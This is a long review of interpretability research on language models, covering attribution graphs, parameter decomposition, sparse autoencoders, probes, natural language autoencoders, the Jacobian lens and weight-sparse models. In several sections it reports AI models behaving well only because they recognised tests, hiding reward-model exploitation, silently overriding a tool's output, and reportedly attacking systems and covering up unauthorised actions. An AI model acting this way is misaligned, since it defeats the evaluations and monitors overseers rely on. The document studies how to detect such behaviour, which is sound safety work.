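4. They calculate each contribution as the earlier feature's activation times the weight of its connection to the later one. A feature active at 2 with a connection of 1.5 contributes 3.
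5. They discard the features and connections that matter least to the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

The result is an attribution graph. Even after pruning, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that other groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models.

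Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It could have done so in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

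The graph contained both paths. In the two-step path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activated features that promote the word "Austin".

Since the graph describes a substitute for the model, the researchers tested the graph against the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these while the model processed the original prompt, it answered "Sacramento".

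The swap is strong evidence for the Texas step, because a model that relied only on a direct link from Dallas would still have output "Austin". The evidence for the direct link is weaker. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a toy model that the sparsity penalty can lead a cross-layer transcoder to replace a chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts that produce the same answers. Some shortcuts in a real graph might therefore be artifacts of the method.

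Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model could plan a rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

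Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also don't explain why attention layers attend to particular tokens, which was a crucial step in one of the circuits they studied. The researchers think there is a very significant chance that the method would miss computation that matters for safety, so a search that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

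### Decomposing the weights instead

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks lists of features have a deeper problem. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, he imagines a model that represents a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Each animal is a combination of these attributes, so it has its own direction in the same fifty-dimensional space. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies.

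The activations can be written as either the sum of the active animals or the sum of their attributes, but adding both sums together would count everything twice. Neither list makes the whole model simple, even though each circuit in it is simple. If researchers list animals, a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections to them, and if they list attributes, a circuit that reads "elephant" has fifty connections to those.

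A commenter objected that the attributes are the true units in this example, because the model cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that calling them the units doesn't help anyone find the circuits that respond to elephants. He proposes looking for the circuits first, by dividing up the weights, and then seeing which directions they read and write.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three requirements for dividing up weights in this way. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a complete, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They wrote each weight matrix as

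W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … .

Each term is a rank-one matrix. It measures how much of the direction v the incoming activations contain and adds that much of the direction u to the output.

A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down but also tests them. If a piece has an importance of 0, the researchers must be able to turn it off, leave it on or set it anywhere in between without changing the model's output. This must hold for every combination of unimportant pieces, because two pieces might cancel each other out and seem unnecessary only when both are off. There are too many combinations to try, so the method samples some at random and uses an optimisation procedure, called an adversary, to search for the most damaging ones.

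Without this requirement, the method could produce a separate piece for every text in the training data, each giving the right output for that text alone. The pieces would reproduce the model's answers perfectly without explaining them. The requirement also allows explanations of individual answers to be combined. If one set of pieces accounts for one answer and another set accounts for a second, the two sets together should still produce both.

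The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many had clear roles. In one attention layer, a piece that responds to "it" and another that responds to forms of "to be" together detect phrases such as "it is". When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method more pieces, it left the extra ones unused, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect the network's own structure.

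The researchers also edited the model by hand to make it complete emoticons as surprised faces. They did this by changing the output direction of a piece that responds to the start of an emoticon. They had picked the task because it seemed to involve few pieces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. In the forum post that announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. One such model, Kimi K3, has about 40,000 times as many weights as the model they decomposed.

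### What the decomposed version loses

If researchers have found all the parts of a model, they should be able to run the parts in its place and get the same behaviour. So far, they get a worse model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, and the resulting model's top choice for the next token matched the original's in only 50% of cases. The test excluded the easiest tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

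More computing power helps, but with diminishing returns. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), Gao's team at OpenAI trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and found that the error followed the curve

0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084),

where C is the computing power spent on the autoencoder as a fraction of what GPT-4's own training took. If the trend held, an autoencoder that cost as much to train as GPT-4 would still miss about 15% of the variation in the activations, and no budget would bring the figure below 9%. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds a similar floor, at about 19%, for one layer of Google's Gemma 9B as the number of features grows.

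How bad such losses are depends on how one measures them. The usual measure of a language model's performance is its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. Researchers have often reported the share of loss "recovered":

1 − (loss with the autoencoder − original loss) / (loss with the layer's output deleted − original loss).

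If a model's loss is 2, rises to 3 when the autoencoder is inserted and rises to 13 when the layer's output is deleted, the autoencoder has recovered 1 − 1/11, or 91%, of the loss. Bushnaq argues that this figure is misleading because deleting the output wrecks the model, and almost anything looks good by comparison. He prefers to measure how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that performs as badly as the one with the autoencoder inserted. The best result he knew of was from OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, which had 16 million features. Inserting it at a single layer reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. He guessed that most autoencoders scored between 1% and 10%.

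Bushnaq and colleagues later applied a similar measure to their own method, by finding the point in training at which the original model had performed as well as the decomposed version.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces on, without the small remainder they fail to capture | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces turned down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
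| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes 88% of the training, because the late stages of training improve the loss only slightly. Those stages are also when a model picks up much of its rarer and subtler knowledge. These figures compare well with GPT-4's 10%, since they cover nearly all of the model's weight matrices instead of one layer, but the two models differ so much that the comparison is rough.

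People who replied to Bushnaq mostly agreed that the percentage usually reported makes autoencoders look better than they are. One pointed out that converting a loss into computing power is hard because it requires an accurate curve of how performance grows with training. Another guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite the damage, and thought researchers should judge them by how much they help with practical tasks. This is a good argument for partial understanding, but it does little for someone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour, which could easily be in the part the autoencoders fail to capture.

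Recovering a network's performance wouldn't be enough to explain it either. As Bushnaq notes, a network's own neurons reproduce its performance perfectly and explain very little. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same small transformer from different random starting points. Their reconstruction error levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but at that point their features agreed across autoencoders no better than random features would. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations well before it learns features that another training run would also find.

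In Bushnaq and colleagues' method, an adversary can find harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that greatly change the model's predictions. After 20 search steps, the predictions had moved away from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 160 steps by 25. If the original was certain of the next word, 0.83 would correspond to giving that word a probability of 44%, and 25 to about one in 100 billion. The researchers don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every attack, since an adversary can add up tiny effects that would never coincide in normal use, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

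### What full understanding would have to show

Gao proposes two kinds of test. In one, researchers check the features by writing down when each should be active, replacing the real activations with the ones their descriptions predict, and seeing whether the model still works. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this with a layer of Gemma 2 9B and concluded that its explanations needed improvement before they could replace one layer, let alone a whole model.

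The other test checks the circuits. An explanation of how a model forms acronyms might mention only the first letter of each word. If that explanation is right, researchers can replace the activations for "Digital" with those for "Domestic" and the acronym should stay the same. A full test would make every swap that the explanation permits, throughout the network. Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest such metrics, so researchers use weaker ones. He considers this healthy because it gives the field something to improve on.

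Bushnaq and colleagues say a full explanation should be an algorithm that can perform the network's task. Attribution graphs don't qualify because they record how much one part influenced another on a given input, and nobody can calculate the network's output from a graph alone.

One commenter told Gao that full understanding was probably unattainable because, as Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue, a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve the problem, because being certain of the answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Arguments that fall short of certainty are also difficult to make in practice, because some parts of a model work against the main answer and others compensate when an investigator removes something. The commenter still wanted the research to continue,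 partly because its results seem more likely to apply to future systems.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to get around the limits of human memory with explanations that a computer can use to estimate a network's behaviour, whether or not a person could read them. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, both hold for one input in 100 million, and a million random tests would probably never trigger the behaviour. An explanation that identified both conditions would allow a computer to estimate that probability without running the tests. If the explanation also showed that the second condition holds in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the estimate would rise to one in 100,000.

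By the Center's standard, such estimates should be at least as accurate as those made by sampling the network's behaviour with the same computing power. Meeting this standard would be a real answer to the problem of rare failures, but it is a long way off for large models. In January 2026 the Center released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each, as challenges that nobody had fully solved.

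Gao's next milestone is an "interpretable GPT-1", which would mean understanding a 2018 language model with 117 million weights. He thinks studying it would teach researchers how to tackle GPT-2. As evidence of progress, he says that describing a circuit for a simple behaviour took more than two dozen whole attention heads in 2022, while his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The team did this in new models that it trained to be sparse, so the comparison overstates progress on ordinary models.

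Amodei is the only one of these advocates to give dates. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Both are more modest than full decompilation, from which two leading teams have since retreated. He also worried that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Goodfire calls the timeline uncertain and says success is not guaranteed. Gao gives no timeline and allows that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

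## The view that partial readings are enough

Two teams that did much of the work towards fully understanding neural networks now put most of their effort elsewhere. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, and Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Both teams think that understanding a small part of a network can already change what a company does with it, and neither has concluded that networks are unreadable.

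### Google DeepMind's change of course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team now chooses its work. The team starts with a problem it expects to matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It then looks for a "proxy task", a related task on today's models with a result that researchers can check. Examples include discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

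The team tries the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and invents new ones only when those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that tests what they think they have learned.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team there responded with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers make one by taking the difference between the model's activations on two prompts that differ mainly in one concept, in this case whether the model is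 being tested. When the team subtracted such a vector during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, or lower, because interfering with activations can itself cause bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. But the experiment gave Anthropic a good reason not to rely on the 0%, and it required very little understanding of Sonnet 4.5. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

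### Probes against sparse autoencoders

The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but it couldn't say how a smaller error would be useful or how small the error had to be. The team learned more by testing autoencoders on a task and comparing their results with a probe's.

A linear probe calculates a score from the activations h:

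score = w · h + b

Researchers collect labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate them. A sparse-autoencoder probe does the same with a few of the autoencoder's features in place of the raw activations. This version generally did no better on unfamiliar data. The team had expected it to, because a classifier built from meaningful features should depend less on accidental patterns in its training examples.

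The team had published the details in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. A single autoencoder feature couldn't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even in the training data. A combination of about twenty features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

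One likely reason is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If ĥ is the reconstruction and e is the error, then h = ĥ + e, and the probe's score is

w · ĥ + w · e + b.

A probe that works from the features never receives the second term. If a harmful prompt scores 3 and 2 of that comes from e, the probe misses most of the evidence.

Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. A probe can detect only what someone has already chosen to look for and collected examples of. Nanda and colleagues therefore still consider autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

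More recent evidence also favours labelled examples when the question is clear. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text without extra training. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Good labels for deception are hard to get. Researchers can stage lies, but nobody has a collection of real models' secret plans to train a probe on. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score highly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still fail to detect strategic deception.

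### Whether tasks are the right measure

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what mechanics and evolution would change, especially before they had developed the theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability research takes more resources than black-box methods but has to compete with them on the same metrics, so work survives if it beats the baseline, whether or not it produces understanding.

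Judging interpretability work by how well it performs a task can overlook what it shows about a model. When Bushnaq and colleagues edited their small model by hand to change its emoticons, ordinary fine-tuning worked better, but the edit confirmed that they had correctly identified what one piece of the network does. Nanda and colleagues can partly accommodate such cases, because they count any falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task. They also call full reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several, though they want to judge it by its practical benefits rather than its approximation error.

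How much the objection matters depends on how much time is left before artificial general intelligence arrives. The DeepMind team wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if artificial general intelligence arrived in two to five. Newton's kind of research is a poor fit for that schedule. Somebody who expects decades of further progress should give the objection much more weight.

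### Why Anthropic made a similar move

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for full understanding. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of model cognition at other levels of detail.

DeepMind's team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, while Lindsey mostly cites new demands on Anthropic's team. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and Anthropic wants to catch such behaviour during training and use. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write. Lindsey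 wants tools that monitor activations directly, and research that helps predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

Two tools that Anthropic published in 2026 suit this programme. Both turn activations into words, and neither requires an account of the whole network.

### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

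1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record an activation h, which is the residual stream for one token at one layer. They scale it to a length of 1.
2. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. They give the description to the reconstructor, which produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
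4. They calculate the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² and adjust the reconstructor's weights by gradient descent to make it smaller.
5. They train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance. If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.4, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the first.

The verbalizer has to be trained with reinforcement learning because its output is words, and gradient descent can't adjust a word slightly, as it can a number.

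Training can't usefully start from unmodified copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never seen an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, and they first trained both copies on these lists. After this step, the pair typically captured 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

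The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and some early runs without the first stage degenerated into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To check whether the final versions relied on such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was apparently in the ordinary meaning of the words.

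#### What they revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to study Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the user's message mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to persistently treat the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that somebody had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language.

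They also studied a case in which the model ignored a tool's output. The user asked for a sum whose answer was 491, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the account of the arithmetic, with features for "ends in 91" outweighing those for "ends in 92".

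The most important findings for safety concerned tests. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It didn't blackmail him, and in the transcript the researchers present, it never wrote that it suspected a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

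To measure this more broadly, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if the description of any of them mentioned a test. This method flagged 4% of transcripts in a sample of ordinary coding sessions. It flagged more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

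These checks are good evidence that NLAs detect something real, but the percentages don't measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's text did, probably because few of the 50 sampled tokens fell near the relevant words.

#### The audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on an auditing game, in which an investigator has to find a property that someone deliberately trained into a model. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

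The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited the reward model. Agents that could only talk to the model and use an NLA succeeded without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the experiment. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

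The NLA gave no advantage when agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the Oxford documents, since they often found them almost at once. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. An NLA trained on a later layer identified individual biases but never the underlying idea, so an auditor who chose the wrong layer would have missed it. The result is still encouraging for an outsider without the training data.

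#### Why a readable description may be false

NLAs make many false statements. When given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. A description like this can still earn a high reward, because the reconstructor needs only enough information to get close to the activation. If "Korean royal history" provides most of that information, an invented title lowers the reward only slightly. When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

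The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it can guess. It might recognise a situation in which a model would plausibly be scheming and describe a scheme that isn't in the activation. A central complaint of *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is that the tool can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which sentence.

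Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and trusting claims more when they recur across several tokens. Both rules work for claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original. No one knows whether they work equally well for claims about the model's thinking, which can't be checked this way. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and test the important ones by other methods, as they did with the vodka prompt and the training data.

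Such checks take time, and the tool is also slow. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for transcripts much longer than that, although audits often involve longer ones.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes less compute and produces a ranked list of words. The tool is meant to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

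The Jacobian lens improves on an older method, the logit lens. A language model ends by multiplying its final residual stream by a matrix, W_U, that gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this matrix to an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. It works badly if earlier layers represent concepts in different directions from the last one. The Jacobian lens first converts the earlier activation into the form the last layer uses.

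The translation is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final stream changes when researchers slightly change one number in the earlier stream. For layer ℓ, the lens uses the average

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts, over the positions t where the change is made, and over the positions t′ where its effect appears, which can be the same token or any later one. To read an activation h_ℓ, researchers calculate

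softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency to mention something from the effect of one particular prompt. If a direction raises the score of "bug" by 2 in almost every context, its average effect is about 2. Another direction might raise the score of "yes" by 4, but only in one context in a hundred, for an average of 0.04. The lens would associate the first direction with "bug" and mostly ignore the second's link to "yes".

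When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did so, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the activations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that were otherwise hidden. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

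The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a proposal in neuroscience that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that many brain processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the directions found by the lens play a similar role. When they suppressed these directions, the model remained fluent but struggled with more complex reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that, for auditing, the comparison matters less than whether the lens works, and concludes that the lens clearly finds something significant.

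Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. Nanda reproduced some of the findings on an open model in one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. But *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

The lens has no single reading for a concept that takes more than one token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also lists words without showing how they are related, so "trick" could mean that the model is planning a trick or that it suspects one. But the lens needs little enough computation to run all the time. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis, found that monitoring a small set of words adds almost nothing to the computation needed to generate text.

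Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found a flaw in the original lens. It counts every starting position equally when averaging, although some positions give very noisy values. If nine positions give an entry of 1 and a tenth gives −19, the average is −1, which has the wrong sign. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. It also calculates the Jacobians in a way that works better in early layers, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

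### What a clean reading is worth

None of these tools can show that a model has no dangerous plan. A probe tests for one thing, an NLA captures at most about 80% of the variation at one layer, and the Jacobian lens shows only what a model is ready to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to express the trigger in words. A tool that relies on words could miss it completely.

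In a May 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor any other current approach would provide high reliability, and that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several.

A reading that finds nothing can still be useful evidence. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is hiding a dangerous plan, and its tool would find such a plan 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4%. But the 60% is hard to know, because researchers can measure it only on models whose secrets they planted themselves. If the tool would catch only 10% of plans that a model had developed and hidden on its own, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%.

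Adding layers of checks helps if they fail in different cases. If behavioural tests catch 80% of dangerous models and a probe catches half of the rest, 10% get past both. But if the probe misses every model that the tests miss, 20% still get through. Tools that read activations should be partly independent of behavioural tests, since a model that controls its answers doesn't necessarily control its activations. It is not yet known how much of this independence remains when a model is capable enough to understand its monitors.

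Partial tools provide stronger evidence when they find something than when they find nothing. Anthropic did not need to understand the rest of Opus 4.6 to correct the mistranslated training data, or the rest of Sonnet 4.5 to stop trusting a score of 0%. Developers can make many decisions this way, such as whether to investigate further, delay a release or change the training. But neither DeepMind's team nor Anthropic's now offers the proof of safety that a regulator might require before approving a system.

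## The view that systems should be built to be legible

Probes, lenses and autoencoders all examine a network after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that this is too late. Ordinary training rewards a model only for accurate predictions, not for organising its computation into parts a person could follow. *From Found to Designed* (2026) similarly argues that concepts should be a design choice as basic as how a model splits text into tokens.

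Small readable systems certainly exist. The dispute is over what readability costs in a system capable enough for people to want to use.

### Setting most of the weights to zero

A neuron with five inputs may be easier to explain than one with four thousand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the idea that models could be easier to understand if they had many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections for each. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues built such models by forcing most weights to be exactly zero.

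Training begins with every weight in use. After each training step, the procedure keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the others to zero. If a matrix held only the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the procedure kept two, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. A weight that has been set to zero can return to use if a later step changes it enough. The share of weights kept falls steadily through the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

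The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could do it. They gave every neuron and channel an on-off switch. A channel is a single number that a layer reads, writes or uses for attention. Switching a part off fixes it at its average activation. An optimisation procedure then switched off as many parts as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

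One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. At the opening mark, a neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. An attention head in a later layer multiplies a number from the current token (the query) by a number from each earlier token (the key), and attends most to the tokens with the highest product. The query is always about the same positive number and the key comes from the quote detector, so the head attends to the opening mark. If the product were 5 there and 0 at nineteen other tokens, the opening mark would get 89% of the attention.
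3. The head copies the type from the opening mark to the current token. A positive number makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single one more likely.

The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. It still does the task when the researchers fix everything else at its average value, and the model does badly when they remove only the circuit.

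Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far, with a high average indicating that one list is inside another. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100. From this circuit, whose few connections can be drawn on a page, Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would treat a long nested list as a flat one, and it did. An explanation ought to allow predictions of this kind. Long nested lists also caused the error in ordinary "dense" models of similar ability, in which nearly all weights are nonzero.

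Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall performance. But the researchers could only partly explain how a model keeps track of a variable's type, and in harder tasks many parts still served several functions.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On the H100, a widely used AI chip, the units built for solid blocks do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think better software could make sparse models somewhat more efficient, but they don't expect them ever to match frontier models.

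They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that Barez and colleagues still report in late 2026. Kimi K3 has at least tens of thousands of times as many. More encouragingly, when the researchers made a model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and easier to read.

Since nobody will run a frontier product this way, Gao's team also tried using a sparse model as a translation of a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", small learned maps that convert one model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote mark. The researchers suggest training a sparse translation for one narrow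 subject, such as deception, which would take far less compute than translating everything. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also starts from a trained dense model, but rewrites its weights as products of sparse matrices.

### Whether the small circuits are real

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Circuits in the sparse models were again usually smaller, and they looked readable. Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, continuing a sentence about a male name with "is" and one about a female name with "when". No sensible model would do this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

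A circuit can also get the right answers by a different method from the full model's. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A model can complete these correctly by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model must have been doing something like the former, since it was still right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences, so they had apparently been using the second method.

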